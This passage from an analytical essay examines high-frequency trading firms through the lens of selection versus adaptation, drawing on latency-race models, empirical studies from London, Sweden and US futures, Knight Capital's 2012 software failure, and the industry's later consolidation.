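where the first sum is selection and the second is change within firms. This is a form of Price's equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. Holm (2014), in *The significance of structural transformation to productivity growth*, recommends it to economists, with extra terms for firms that enter or leave. If A had stopped trading altogether, the average would have dropped to 2 milliseconds, and the exit term would have captured A's departure.

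Other methods divide the same 2.8 milliseconds differently. A widely used one, from Lucia Foster and colleagues, weights A's improvement by its original share and adds a term for the overlap between the two changes. Another uses the average of the starting and final values throughout.

| Method | Selection | A's own change | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price's equation | 1.6 | 1.2 | none |
| Foster and colleagues | 1.6 | 2.0 | −0.8 |
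| Averaged values | 1.2 | 1.6 | none |

Whether selection is the larger or the smaller part therefore depends on a convention, partly because we don't know the order of events. If A lost its business first and then sped up, the split of 1.6 for selection and 1.2 for adaptation is correct. If A sped up first, it cut the average by 2.0 while it still had half the market, and its later loss of share accounts for only 0.8. We could determine the order from monthly records, but not from yearly ones.

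Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation also depends on the level of analysis. Suppose A had been running two programs, an old one that reacted in 18 milliseconds and a new one that reacted in 2, and split its trading equally between them. If it then gave the new program three quarters of its trading, its average would fall from 10 to 6 without any program getting faster. The first calculation treated this fall as adaptation by A, but at the level of programs it is selection, and so is the entire 2.8. Holm applies Price's equation at two levels, to industries and to the firms within them, and the same approach would work for firms and their strategies.

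This arithmetic does not establish causes. A may have lost share because it was slow, or because its managers decided to trade less. The second term also combines A's own inventions with anything it copied from B, so measuring imitation would require separate evidence about hiring and purchases.

### What it would take to do this for real firms

Most decompositions of this kind concern productivity in manufacturing, and they usually show that selection contributes little. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, applied one method to 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, using data from 2000 to 2007. Improvement inside firms outweighed the movement of business between them in all four countries. The researchers also tested selection more directly by checking whether productive firms grew faster,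 and found a weak relationship.

Manufacturing is an uncertain guide to trading, though, because a factory cannot take over a rival's customers in a microsecond. The results also depend on the measure of firm size. Holm cites a study of US manufacturing in which selection accounted for 85% of the change in labour productivity between 1977 and 1982, with firms weighted by hours worked. Studies that weight firms by sales find very little selection. Researchers studying trading firms would have to choose among volume, capital and revenue, and a firm such as Virtu, with few staff and millions of trades, would look very different under each.

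For each period, a researcher would need to know a firm's identity across all its accounts, its share of trading in a given market, its reaction time, and, if it stopped trading, when and why. When and why a firm stopped is hard to establish. Dosi and colleagues, for example, could not tell firms that had closed from firms that were missing from the database.

The Swedish records that Baron and colleagues used are nearly adequate for this question. The steady average reaction time they published does not answer it alone, since trading could have shifted heavily towards the fastest firms while the slow ones stayed slow and kept the average up. The records cover only 16 firms, so one firm's change of plan could determine the result. The US futures records cover more firms but identify them by account, so a firm that moved its trading to a new account could look like an exit followed by an entry.

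Separating strategies would require still more detailed data. Under MiFID II, European exchanges must be able to identify the different algorithms behind their members' orders, so regulators could in principle follow individual programs as they gain and lose business. Outside researchers rarely get such data. It is unclear whether anyone has done this decomposition for trading firms at either level.

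## Why a small lead in speed can decide who earns

Selection can act on a trait only if the trait affects which firms make money, and speed is the best-documented example among trading firms. In most industries, a firm that is 1% better than its rivals earns a little more than they do, but in a race for a stale quote, a firm that arrives a microsecond late gets nothing. A firm's place in the speed ranking (its relative latency) may therefore matter more than its reaction time in microseconds.

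### A model of the race

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) model this contest in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*. They assume that everyone agrees on what a share is worth and sees any news about it at the same instant. One fast firm acts as market maker, offering to sell at a small amount *h*, the half-spread, above this value and to buy at *h* below it. Investors arrive at random and trade at these prices, so the market maker earns *h* from each of them.

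When news moves the value by more than *h*, one of the two quotes becomes stale, and the market maker races all the other fast firms to reach it. The exchange handles messages one at a time, even if they were sent simultaneously. With *N* equally fast firms, each comes first in 1/*N* of the races.

Suppose that investors make 100 trades a minute, of one share each, and that the value jumps by one cent 10 times a minute. A firm that buys at *h* above the old value, just after the value has risen by a cent, gains 1 − *h* cents, and the market maker loses the same amount. The market maker escapes in 1/*N* of the races and loses the rest, so its income in cents per minute is

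100*h* − 10(1 − *h*)(*N* − 1)/*N*.

Each of the other firms earns

10(1 − *h*)/*N*.

These two incomes have to be equal. If quoting paid better, another firm would offer investors slightly better prices and take over their business. If it paid worse, the market maker would give it up and join the snipers. Setting the two equal gives

100*h* = 10(1 − *h*),

so *h* is 1/11, or about 0.09 cents. The prize pool for which the firms race is 10(1 − *h*), or about 9.1 cents a minute. Investors pay for all of it through the spread, since 100*h* is also 9.1 cents.

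The spread does not depend on the number of firms, whereas in an ordinary market new competitors would push the price of the service down. With more rivals, the market maker loses more races, but it would also win fewer if it switched to sniping, and the two effects cancel. Five firms would earn 1.8 cents a minute each and ten would earn 0.9, but investors would pay the same spread.

In the equation, the size of the pool depends on how often investors trade and on how often and how far the value jumps, but not on reaction times. If every firm cut its reaction time from a tenth of a second to ten microseconds, each would still win 1/*N* of the races and the pool would be the same size.

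### Why equally fast firms do not get rich

Each firm still has to keep up, because if one of five firms falls behind, it loses every race. It could go on posting quotes, but at a half-spread of 0.09 cents its losses to faster firms would exactly cancel its income from investors. If all five spend an extra cent a minute on speed, each still wins a fifth of the races and is a cent a minute worse off. Aldridge describes the race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each party's best choice for itself leaves all of them worse off.

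Suppose that top speed costs one cent a minute and any firm can buy it. Nine firms can cover that cost from a pool of 9.1 cents, but a tenth would push each firm's income below that cost. The nine firms spend almost the entire pool on speed. Budish and colleagues consider this spending a waste and blame the design of exchanges. They would replace that design with batch auctions, which treat all orders arriving within, say, a tenth of a second as simultaneous.

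In this model, a small lead is valuable, but no firm keeps one. If some firms keep winning, there must be another cause, such as unequal ability to be first. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, list what firms use in these races, including microwave links, undersea cables, trading programs built into hardware, and space on the rooftops of exchanges. They suggest that skilled people may matter most. Rooftop space is limited, and a good engineering team is hard to copy.

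If one of the five firms in the example instead won 60% of races and the other four won 10% each, the half-spread would stay the same, because the comparison between quoting and sniping comes out the same for every firm. Each firm's income would be its share of wins multiplied by the pool, so the leader would earn 5.5 cents a minute and each rival 0.9 cents. If top speed cost each firm a cent a minute, the leader would keep 4.5 cents and all four rivals would lose money, giving them a reason to leave if the leader's advantage persisted.

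### Price gaps between futures and funds

Budish and colleagues looked for these races in the prices of the E-mini futures contract and SPY, a fund whose shares trade like a stock. Both track the S&P 500 index. Their prices move together over longer intervals, but hardly at all within a millisecond. When the future rises first, a fast firm can buy the fund at its old price and sell the future.

These gaps closed much faster as firms invested in speed. The median gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, according to a summary by the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The profit from exploiting a gap did not shrink. A firm that took 50 milliseconds to react could have caught the typical gap in 2005 but would have missed it in 2011.

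This is what the model predicts. Faster reactions changed the speed a firm needed to win but not how much there was to win. The price data do not identify the winners, so they cannot show whether the same firm kept winning or several took turns. They also cover only one pair of investments. The economists estimated that the trade was worth about $75 million a year in total, less than a fifth of the trading income that Virtu alone reported for 2013.

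### Races on the London Stock Exchange

To estimate the value of all such races, researchers have to find them. Ordinary exchange data show trades, new offers and successful cancellations, but not the firms that tried to hit a stale quote and arrived too late, so a race among five firms looks like a single trade.

Aquilina and colleagues solved this problem with message data, which contain everything that firms send to an exchange and everything it sends back. The exchange notifies a losing sniper that there was nothing for its order to trade with, and a losing market maker that it was too late to cancel. O'Neill worked for the Financial Conduct Authority, the British market regulator, and the researchers obtained the messages through a legal request to the exchange. The messages covered the 350 largest British listed companies over nine weeks in autumn 2015. NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock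 Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary of the study, puts the total at 2.2 billion messages over 43 trading days.

A typical stock among the 100 largest had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. In the most common kind of race, the winner beat the first loser by only 5 to 10 microseconds. The exchange's computers added small random delays, and in about 4% of races the winning message had arrived slightly after the losing one. A lead smaller than those delays therefore improves a firm's odds but doesn't guarantee a win.

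The average race was worth only about £2, and even one more valuable than 90% of the others brought in only about £7. About a fifth of races lost money, judged by the market price one second later. Racing is much safer than ordinary market making, where Virtu reported that nearly half of its trades were unprofitable. At 537 races a day, the prizes in one large stock totaled roughly £1,070 a day, or about £107,000 across 100 such stocks.

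Races accounted for 22% of trading volume in the 100 largest stocks. This share depends on how close together messages must be to count as a race, and it rose to 44% when the economists allowed gaps of up to 3 milliseconds.

A few firms did most of the racing. The top three had about 55% of the wins and 66% of the losses, and the top six had 82% and 87%. A firm that was reliably first would have had many wins and few losses, so the leaders' large share of losses suggests that they were close enough in speed to keep beating one another. These totals don't show whether one leader won much more often than the others.

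The top six firms placed about 80% of the orders that hit quotes in races, measured by volume, but posted only 42% of the quotes available to hit, while slower participants posted the other 58%. In the original model, fast firms do all the quoting, but Aquilina and colleagues show that it also allows slow firms to quote. As in the example above, a slow firm that loses every race can still break even, because investors pay it enough to cover the losses.

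The economists express the cost to investors as a tax on trading. Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of a percent) of all trading volume, or 0.53 basis points of the volume outside races. On £10,000 of trading outside races, that is 53 pence out of a spread cost of just over £3. They calculate that trading would have cost investors about 17% less without these races.

They also estimate that the total at stake in the world's stock markets is around $5 billion a year. They extrapolated this figure from nine weeks of data on one exchange, so it indicates the order of magnitude at best. The evidence on how often races occurred and how narrowly firms won them is much stronger, because the messages record both directly.

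### Rank and revenue in Sweden

The London study shows how narrow the margins are, but the Swedish study by Baron and colleagues is better for measuring what a high rank is worth, because it follows individual firms for five years. Each month the economists ranked the firms by their best reaction times and compared their revenue in 25 large stocks.

Firms with shorter reaction times tended to earn more revenue. But when the economists also accounted for each firm's rank by speed, rank predicted revenue and reaction time no longer clearly did. A firm outside the five fastest earned about 10,900 kronor a day. Being among the five fastest added about 15,500, and being the fastest added another 24,600. The fastest firm thus earned about 51,000 kronor a day (some $6,000), nearly five times as much as a firm outside the top five. These estimates control for how long firms held their positions,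 how large those positions were and how often the firms took liquidity.

Revenue here means trading gains before fees and other costs. The sums are small because they cover only 25 stocks, while these firms trade all over the world. They are also imprecise. A rough 95% confidence interval for the fastest firm's extra revenue, beyond what it gained from being in the top five, runs from under 1,000 kronor a day to nearly 49,000. Rank and reaction time are also closely related, so their effects are hard to separate with only 16 firms.

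The fastest firm in Sweden sometimes had a large lead. In 2010 the five fastest firms had an average reaction time of over 1,280 microseconds, about 20 times the leader's own, so the leader was typically more than a millisecond ahead of its nearest rivals. By 2014 the other four had almost caught up. The five-year averages therefore combine years with large and small leads. The claim that a few microseconds can decide a race rests more on the London evidence.

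Baron and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other measures of speed. One was how often a firm was first in line when a gap opened in the order book. The other was a firm's average reaction time across all its reactions under a millisecond, instead of only its fastest ones.

| Measure of speed | Extra revenue for the top five (kronor a day) | Further extra for the fastest firm |
|---|---|---|
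| Best reaction times | 15,500 | 24,600 |
| First in line at a new price | 9,600 (could be chance) | 51,700 |
| Average of quick reactions | 13,800 (could be chance) | 19,600 (could be chance) |

All six estimates point in the same direction, and the economists describe the pattern as much the same on all three measures. But on the third measure both estimates could be due to chance, and the top five stand out clearly only if one ignores the other differences between firms. The second measure gives the strongest support for a winner-take-all contest, because nearly all the advantage goes to the firm in first place. It is also unaffected by errors in the time stamps, since it depends only on the order in which offers arrived.

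In the 2018 journal version, Baron and colleagues kept their main conclusion that differences in relative latency account for large differences in performance.

### More trades or better trades

The conclusion that fast firms made more trades, not better ones, comes from comparing revenue with volume. The fastest firm traded about 680 million kronor a day, and firms outside the top five about 200 million. Dividing the revenue estimates by these volumes gives roughly 75 kronor per million traded for the fastest firm and 55 for the slow ones. The economists found no stable relationship between speed and revenue per million traded.

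But the ratio varied enormously from firm to firm, partly because some firms traded very little, so a real difference between fast and slow firms would be easy to miss. The differences were clearer in the ten seconds after each trade. When a firm outside the top five accepted someone's offer, the price then moved about 4 basis points in its favour. For firms in the top five, it moved about 16% further. Fast firms also did better when others accepted their offers. Ten seconds after such trades, the slower firms had made roughly nothing, while the top five had made about half a basis point more.

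Both results fit the model, in which fast firms hit more stale quotes and leave fewer of their own exposed. Their advantage therefore comes mostly from making more trades, but partly from making better ones. Baron and colleagues also summarize these tests as showing that only rank mattered, but their estimates do not quite support this. Among firms of similar rank, those with shorter reaction times lost less on their posted offers, and the difference was statistically significant. A market maker may therefore gain from withdrawing a quote sooner even if its rank does not change.

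A further test more closely matched the race in the model. The economists identified large moves in Swedish stock-index futures and looked at who traded the stocks in the following second. The five fastest firms were more likely than slower ones to trade in the direction of the news, and less likely to have their own offers taken by someone trading in that direction. The differences were only about one percentage point, perhaps because these races last much less than a second, so most of the trades counted probably came after the race was over.

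### Two colocation upgrades

Fast firms might earn more for reasons other than speed. A company with excellent engineers would probably have both fast systems and good forecasts. Ideally, researchers would separate the effect of speed from that of forecasting by speeding up some firms and leaving the rest alone.

Nasdaq's Stockholm exchange similarly offered customers a faster connection in March 2011 and another in September 2012. The upgrades were optional, and only about half of the eligible members took the second one immediately. Baron and colleagues compared each firm's results in the last full month before an upgrade with its results in the second full month after it. Firms rose in the speed ranking in three cases and fell in four.

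| Average per day | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of firms that rose (kronor) | 9,500 | 52,800 |
| Revenue of firms that fell (kronor) | 31,600 | 32,800 |
| Volume of firms that rose (million kronor) | 416 | 537 |
| Volume of firms that fell (million kronor) | 449 | 398 |

The firms that rose in rank earned more than five times as much as before, but the economists call this result only suggestive because it rests on seven cases. Firms also decided for themselves whether to upgrade, and one that bought a faster connection may have improved its trading programs at the same time. In addition, the firms that rose had started from unusually low revenue. If they had just had a bad month, their results would probably have recovered anyway.

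The figures also don't fully fit the economists' explanation. Volume at the firms that rose in rank increased by only 29%, so most of their extra revenue came from earning more on each krona traded. In the model, one firm's extra wins are also another firm's losses, but the firms that fell in rank earned slightly more revenue even though they lost volume. There may have been more to win in the later months, or the gains may have come at the expense of slower traders outside the group, but there are too few cases to tell. The upgrades therefore support the claim that rank affects revenue, but they would not establish it without the other results.

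### Whether firms spend the winnings on speed

If equally fast firms spent the whole prize pool on speed, their accounts should show large technology costs and little profit. Baron and colleagues collected figures from public filings by five firms between 2009 and 2015. In 2014, fixed costs such as equipment, data and communications took up 17.7% of trading revenue at Virtu, 22.7% at KCG (the company formed when the Chicago trading firm GETCO merged with Knight Capital) and 27.2% at Flow Traders. Across all the firms and years, between 27% and 65% of trading revenue remained after trading costs.

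These margins look too high for firms that had spent most of their winnings on competing with each other, but the cost categories don't include staff pay. If skilled people are the most important input, the filings leave out the largest part of the spending on speed. The firms also earned money in ways besides winning races. So the margins are consistent with unequal ability, but they don't rule out heavy spending to compete for skilled staff.

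Baron and colleagues saw no clear trend in fixed costs within firms, but GETCO's figures look like an exception. GETCO spent 4.5% of its trading revenue on communications and data in 2009 and 17.2% in 2012. This spending roughly doubled, from about $43 million to $91 million, while revenue fell from $955 million to $527 million. Some of the money probably paid for data and connections that had little to do with speed. Still, higher spending alongside lower revenue is what one would expect if rivals were buying the same improvements.

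### How well the evidence has aged

The measurements of races and ranks are all more than ten years old. The American price gaps run to 2011, the Swedish records to 2014 and the London messages to 2015. Teza's own figure for its reaction time in 2016 is about a fiftieth of the best Swedish time in 2014, although the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. Aquilina and colleagues mention a report from April 2021 of dedicated satellite links between markets in North America, Europe and Asia. The winning margins and the list of leading firms have probably changed a good deal. Speed may also explain less of the difference between the firms now that they spend heavily on machine learning.

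The model's reasoning has held up better, because most exchanges still process orders one at a time. The Taiwan Stock Exchange provided a more recent test when it switched from batch auctions to continuous trading in 2020. Aldridge reports that a 2026 study of the switch by Lee and colleagues found that faster traders captured more of the gains. The model predicts this, since continuous trading rewards a trader for arriving microseconds early and a batch auction mostly does not. However, the result concerns faster traders as a group, so it does not show whether many fast firms share the gains or the fastest firm takes nearly all of them.

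## Entry, exit and takeover

If a firm's speed ranking largely determines its earnings, the slowest firms should tend to give up and few newcomers should last. Trading data can show which firms left a market, but not what happened to them afterwards. Checking the prediction therefore also requires company announcements and regulators' orders, which show which firms ceased to exist but mostly cover those large enough to attract attention.

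Firm death and market exit can each happen without the other. Automated Trading Desk, one of the earliest HFT firms, stopped being independent when Citigroup bought it in 2007, but the business went on trading under its new owner. A healthy firm may leave the market for a stock after trying it for three weeks and finding too little profit.

### New accounts in American futures

Baron and colleagues looked for newcomers among the 85 accounts that qualified as HFT firms in the E-mini contract between August 2010 and August 2012. They treated an account as new in the month after its first trade, followed it through the next two months, and compared its daily returns with those of accounts that had been trading longer. They left out 2010 because every account looks new when the records begin.

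The returns are trading gains as a share of the full value of the contracts a firm held. Traders had to put up only about a tenth of that value in cash, so returns on the firms' actual money were probably several times as large.

| Type of account | Daily return, established | Daily return, first month | Extra daily chance of leaving, first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist takers | 0.665% | −0.084% | 1.86 points |
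| Mixed | 0.144% | 0.079% | 0.46 points (could be chance) |
| Specialist market makers | 0.113% | 0.096% (gap could be chance) | 0.17 points (could be chance) |

New takers earned 0.749 percentage points a day less than established ones. On positions worth $10 million, an established taker would have gained $66,500 a day and a new one would have lost $8,400, before paying for staff and equipment. The shortfall was still 0.625 points in the second month and 0.254 in the third.

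New market makers earned nearly as much as established ones from the start. The estimate is precise enough to make it unlikely that they earned much less than half as much. They did somewhat worse in their third month but not in their second, so there is no steady pattern.

A likely reason for the difference is that a market maker earns the spread from its first day, while a taker earns nothing until it is faster or forecasts better than its rivals.

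New takers were also more likely to leave. Their daily risk of exit was 1.86 percentage points higher, which compounds to about 33% over a typical month of 21 trading days. The daily figure is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 0.1 to 3.6 points. It is also probably based on very few firms, because the study counts only 18 specialist takers over the whole two years, and 14 accounts already met that description in August 2010.

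The true failure rate may have been higher, because the sample's minimum of ten active days a month would have excluded an account that opened, lost money for a week and closed.

### Entrants in Swedish stocks

In Sweden, Baron and colleagues dated entry separately for each of the 25 stocks. In its first month trading a stock, a firm earned about 1,900 kronor a day less from that stock than established firms did. The gap was 3,050 kronor in the second month and 780 in the third. The average firm earned about 18,200 kronor a day in all, or roughly 730 per stock if it traded all 25, so entrants probably lost money in the first two months.

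The economists found no significant difference between entrants and established firms in revenue per krona traded. They concluded that entrants caught fewer trading opportunities but did not make worse trades. That is hard to reconcile with the size of the shortfall, because a firm that only traded less would still have earned something. As in the comparison of fast and slow firms, the test could easily have missed a real difference. The losses of new takers in the American data raise the same doubt, because a firm can't lose money just by trading too little.

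Entrants were slower as well, by 44 milliseconds in the first month, 135 in the second and 23 in the third. The study gave each firm a single reaction time for all stocks on a given day, so these figures mean that the firms that entered tended to be slow overall, not that firms were slower in stocks new to them.

An entrant's chance of leaving a stock on any given day in the first month was 1.4 points higher than an established firm's. The extra risk compounds over 21 trading days to

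1 − (1 − 0.014)²¹ ≈ 26%.

This is arithmetic, not a result the economists reported. It assumes that the extra risk is the same every day and excludes the ordinary risk of exit that established firms also faced.

The 26% describes firms leaving individual stocks, not new companies failing within a month. All 16 firms had international operations, and one that had traded elsewhere for ten years would still count as an entrant in its first month in Volvo shares. If it left after three weeks, it may have finished a cheap experiment. A firm that entered all 25 stocks together and then gave up on Sweden would count as 25 entries and 25 exits, although its managers had made only two decisions. Because one decision can produce many observations, the evidence is weaker than their number suggests.

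Existing HFT firms can change a market by entering it. Eleven HFT firms joined the Canadian exchange Alpha over four years, and *High-Frequency Trading Competition* (Brogaard and Garriott, 2019) found that spreads narrowed. But *Competition between High-Frequency Traders, and Market Quality* (Breckenfelder, 2013) found that trading conditions worsened when international HFT firms began competing in Sweden in 2009.

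### Learning or weeding out

The American takers' shortfall shrank by two thirds between the first month and the third. They may have learned (adaptation), or the worst of them may have left (selection), which would raise the average without anyone improving.

Suppose that ten takers enter the market. Three of them lose 1% a day and the other seven earn 0.3%, so the average is

(3 × −1% + 7 × 0.3%) / 10 = −0.09%,

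which is close to the real figure for the first month. If the three losers then quit, the average jumps to 0.3%, although the remaining seven are trading exactly as before. Newcomers left at a high rate, so this effect may explain a good part of the recovery. The published averages cannot separate it from learning. That would require following each firm and comparing the early results of those that stayed with the early results of those that left.

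The Swedish entrants fit neither explanation well, because their shortfall was worse in the second month than in the first. They may have started with small trades and moved to larger ones before they were ready.

Both studies still found that newcomers were generally more fragile, at least when they took liquidity. Hannan and Freeman expected young organizations to fail more often because reliable routines take time to build. At a trading firm, finding out where a program works probably takes the most time.

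### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital's collapse, the best documented of any trading firm, resulted from a software failure rather than from being new or slow. Knight, a New Jersey company, was not a pure HFT firm and traded for customers as well as for itself. It accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed stocks in 2011 and 2012. The program that failed was a router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges at high speed. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, describes the failure.

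In 2003 Knight stopped using a function of the router called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Power Peg used a counter to stop sending small orders once it had filled the customer's full order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if anything had switched it on, but nothing did for seven years.

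The New York Stock Exchange planned to open a new program for small investors' orders on August 1, 2012. Knight wrote code to take part in the program and intended it to replace Power Peg. The new code reused a flag (a marker attached to an order) that had once activated Power Peg. Starting on July 27, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No one checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

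At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, one of Knight's systems started sending staff automatic emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these messages as alarms, and no one acted on them.

When trading began, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg. Over the next 45 minutes, Power Peg made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks while processing 212 customer orders, an average of about 19,000 trades per order and 1,500 trades per second.

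When the market opened, senior staff at Knight noticed large positions building up in one of the company's internal accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. Knight's main monitoring tool did not display the limits or sound an alarm, and it fell behind when volume was heavy. The account also held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where a position had come from.

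Knight had no procedure for when to disconnect a faulty system, so its technologists searched for the problem while the router kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly. New orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time it stopped the router, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares in 80 stocks and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others. Its orders had pushed prices against it. In 37 of the stocks, Knight accounted for over half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Knight lost more than $460 million closing the positions, or about $10 million for each minute the router had malfunctioned.

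### What Knight had and had not learned

Knight had received a warning ten months earlier. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster plans, and one of its trading desks went on using the test data to generate quotes on Monday morning, which cost the company nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but according to the SEC it did not consider more broadly whether its controls would catch mistaken orders from other systems.

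Some strategies in one Knight trading group shut down automatically when they reached a profit or loss limit, much as Virtu's did. The router had no similar control, although it handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed stocks. Knight's reviews under the market access rule did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the certificate that the rule required, but because of a drafting error it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC later fined Knight $12 million (Los Angeles Times, *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine*, 2013).

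The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the disaster, but Knight had little competitive reason to introduce one. The unused code cost nothing between 2005 and 2012, and a rival that spent money cleaning up its servers would have looked slightly less efficient. Selection could act on the defect only after it had caused a loss, and that loss was large enough to threaten the whole company.

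### From Knight to KCG to Virtu

The loss nearly bankrupted Knight. Within days, a group of investors invested $400 million for most of the company. One of them was Getco, the Chicago firm that two former floor traders had founded in 1999. Getco and Virtu then bid against each other for Knight, and Getco won. Getco and Knight combined on July 1, 2013 to form KCG Holdings, which Virtu bought in July 2017 for about $1.4 billion.

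Knight lost its independence but did not leave the market. It was still trading 11 months after the failure, and parts of it survived under two later owners.

Getco had been declining more slowly. In the company accounts that Baron and colleagues collected, most of the fall in its trading revenue came in a single year, when revenue dropped 41% from $897 million in 2011.

| Getco (million dollars) | 2009 | 2012 |
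|---|---|---|
| Trading revenue | 955 | 527 |
| Data, communications and equipment | 79 | 139 |
| Fees to brokers and exchanges | 307 | 186 |
| Left after all trading costs | 569 | 197 |

Getco's costs most closely connected with speed rose by about $60 million, while its revenue fell by $429 million. Fees also fell, presumably because Getco was trading less. The arms race made Getco's business more expensive, but most of the damage came from lower revenue. These figures leave out staff pay, so they may understate the rise in costs.

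The decline did not affect every firm. Virtu's trading revenue rose from $449 million in 2011 to $582 million in 2012, although some of this came from Madison Tyler, an HFT firm it had merged with in mid-2011. Selection would shift business from one firm to another, but Virtu and Getco both traded in so many markets that their total revenues don't show whether Virtu gained the business that Getco lost.

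KCG was not obviously failing when Virtu bought it. Its trading revenue in 2015 was $1,180 million, compared with Virtu's $758 million, and the two firms kept similar shares of their trading revenue after trading costs. But KCG employed several times as many people, and Virtu expected to save money by combining their staff and systems. Revenue alone would therefore have been a poor guide to which firm would survive.

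### The wave of takeovers

Knight and Getco were part of a broader consolidation. CAIA, an association for investment professionals, named Chopper, Infinium, Teza, RGM Advisors, Sun Trading and Getco as HFT firms that had been absorbed by larger ones. Teza does not quite fit that description, because it sold its trading technology but continued as a fund manager.

The better-known foundings and takeovers are:

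| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1999 | Two former floor traders found Getco |
| 2007 | Citigroup buys Automated Trading Desk |
| 2008 | Vincent Viola founds Virtu |
| 2009 | Misha Malyshev founds Teza |
| 2011 | Virtu merges with Madison Tyler |
| 2013 | Getco and Knight combine as KCG |
| 2015 | DRW, a Chicago trading firm, buys Chopper; XTX Markets opens in London |
| 2017 | Quantlab buys technology from Teza; Virtu buys KCG; DRW buys RGM |
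| 2018 | Hudson River Trading takes over Sun Trading |
| 2019 | Virtu buys ITG, a broker |
| 2026 | Virtu, Hudson River Trading and XTX are still independent; Teza is still a fund manager |

The table is much more reliable on takeovers than on closures, since a buyer usually announces a purchase. Most HFT firms are private companies, and a small one can dismiss its staff and return its owners' money without announcing it. The table lists no closures between 2019 and 2026, but some may have gone unrecorded.

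Most buyers were trading firms, so a takeover could spread a defunct firm's methods further than the firm had.

A takeover can also be a good outcome for a firm's owners, as it was when Citigroup bought Automated Trading Desk for about $680 million. Counting every company name that disappears as a failure would group founders who sold at the top of the market with those who ran out of money.

### MacKenzie on the cost of staying in the race

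The fullest explanation of the consolidation is in *How Fragile Is Competition in High-Frequency Trading?*, a March 2019 paper by Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at the University of Edinburgh. His evidence comes mainly from interviews with people in the industry. The University of Edinburgh's *A Material Sociology of High-Frequency Trading* explains that his project promised them anonymity and avoided asking about their firms' secret methods. This probably made them more willing to talk, but it also makes their accounts difficult to check.

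Part of his explanation is the cost of entry. CAIA reports that he cited an estimate by Charles Jones, an economist at Columbia University, that a medium-sized firm trading US stocks would pay about $1.8 million a year just for data from the three main exchange groups. That would be more than a third of the revenue of a firm earning $5 million, but under 0.3% of Virtu's 2014 trading revenue of $685 million. A merged firm needs to pay many such costs only once.

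Some costs of speed are much larger. Prices in Chicago's futures market often move a fraction of a second before stock prices in New Jersey, so firms compete to send price data between the two fastest. Microwaves travel through air at nearly the full speed of light, while light in glass fiber travels at about two thirds of that speed. In *Just how fast?* (2019), MacKenzie reported that companies had built 17 competing microwave links between Chicago and New Jersey since 2010. Only three firms were still competing on that route, and the same three were competing between London and Frankfurt.

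The three firms also competed over the last few hundred metres of the Chicago route. Their dishes were on towers some distance from the exchange's data center, and the fiber between the tower and the building delayed signals by up to a microsecond. A company affiliated with Jump Trading, one of the leading HFT firms, paid $14 million for a field across the road from the data center and put up a small antenna there. Its two competitors then built their own antennas nearby.

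Then the data center's owner built a tower more than 100 metres high inside the grounds, at least 30 metres closer than any of these antennas. Light takes about 100 nanoseconds to travel 30 metres, longer than the 84 nanoseconds in which the fastest trading systems on the German exchange Eurex were by then reacting. MacKenzie expected all three firms to have to rent space on the tower. The owner had promised them cables of equal length, so renting would not give any of them a lead over the others.

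Under the earlier model of the race, this should reduce the number of firms. If top speed cost three times as much in that example, the same prize pool could support only three equally fast firms instead of nine. The drop from 17 links to three fits this, although the 17 may never all have been serious competitors at the same time.

Losing this race does not put a firm out of business, however. A firm that gives up its own microwave link can rent capacity on someone else's, or trade in ways that do not depend on one. Leaving the race is more like exiting a market than closing down, so the figures of 17 and three should not be read as a count of firms that closed.

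### Why less randomness helps the leader

MacKenzie thought that a decline in jitter, the engineers' name for the small random delays in an exchange's computers, was also a cause, and a more basic one than cost. With enough jitter, a slower firm can win often enough to stay in business while it works on becoming faster. According to CAIA, a trader at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange told MacKenzie in 2012 or 2013 that a firm that needed one millisecond for a round trip might do as well there as one that needed 0.9 milliseconds.

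A simple calculation shows how quickly this protection can disappear. Suppose that the leader is ahead by *d* microseconds, and that the exchange adds to each order a random delay of anywhere between zero and *J* microseconds, with every value equally likely. As long as *d* is smaller than *J*, the slower firm wins with probability

(*J* − *d*)² / 2*J*².

The trader's example has a lead of 100 microseconds.

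| Maximum random delay (microseconds) | Races won by the slower firm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 40.5% |
| 200 | 12.5% |
| 100 | none |

In this example, the exchange has improved its computers while both firms' speeds have stayed the same. The slower firm used to win nearly as much as the faster one and now wins nothing. It could then fail even though its programs were as good as before and its costs had not risen.

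Getco's accounts fit this pattern better than they fit rising costs alone, but they don't show how many races it won or lost, so the fit may be a coincidence. The London data from 2015 are a reason for caution, because several firms there were still close enough to keep beating one another. Jitter had not disappeared either. MacKenzie allowed for this, since he thought that one firm or a small number might gain an advantage that others could not afford to overcome.

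He knew of two newcomers, XTX Markets and Headlands Technologies, that had grown as large as the firms that had disappeared. They were few compared with the number of firms lost, but they show that the barriers to entry could be overcome.

### Quiet markets and fewer rivals

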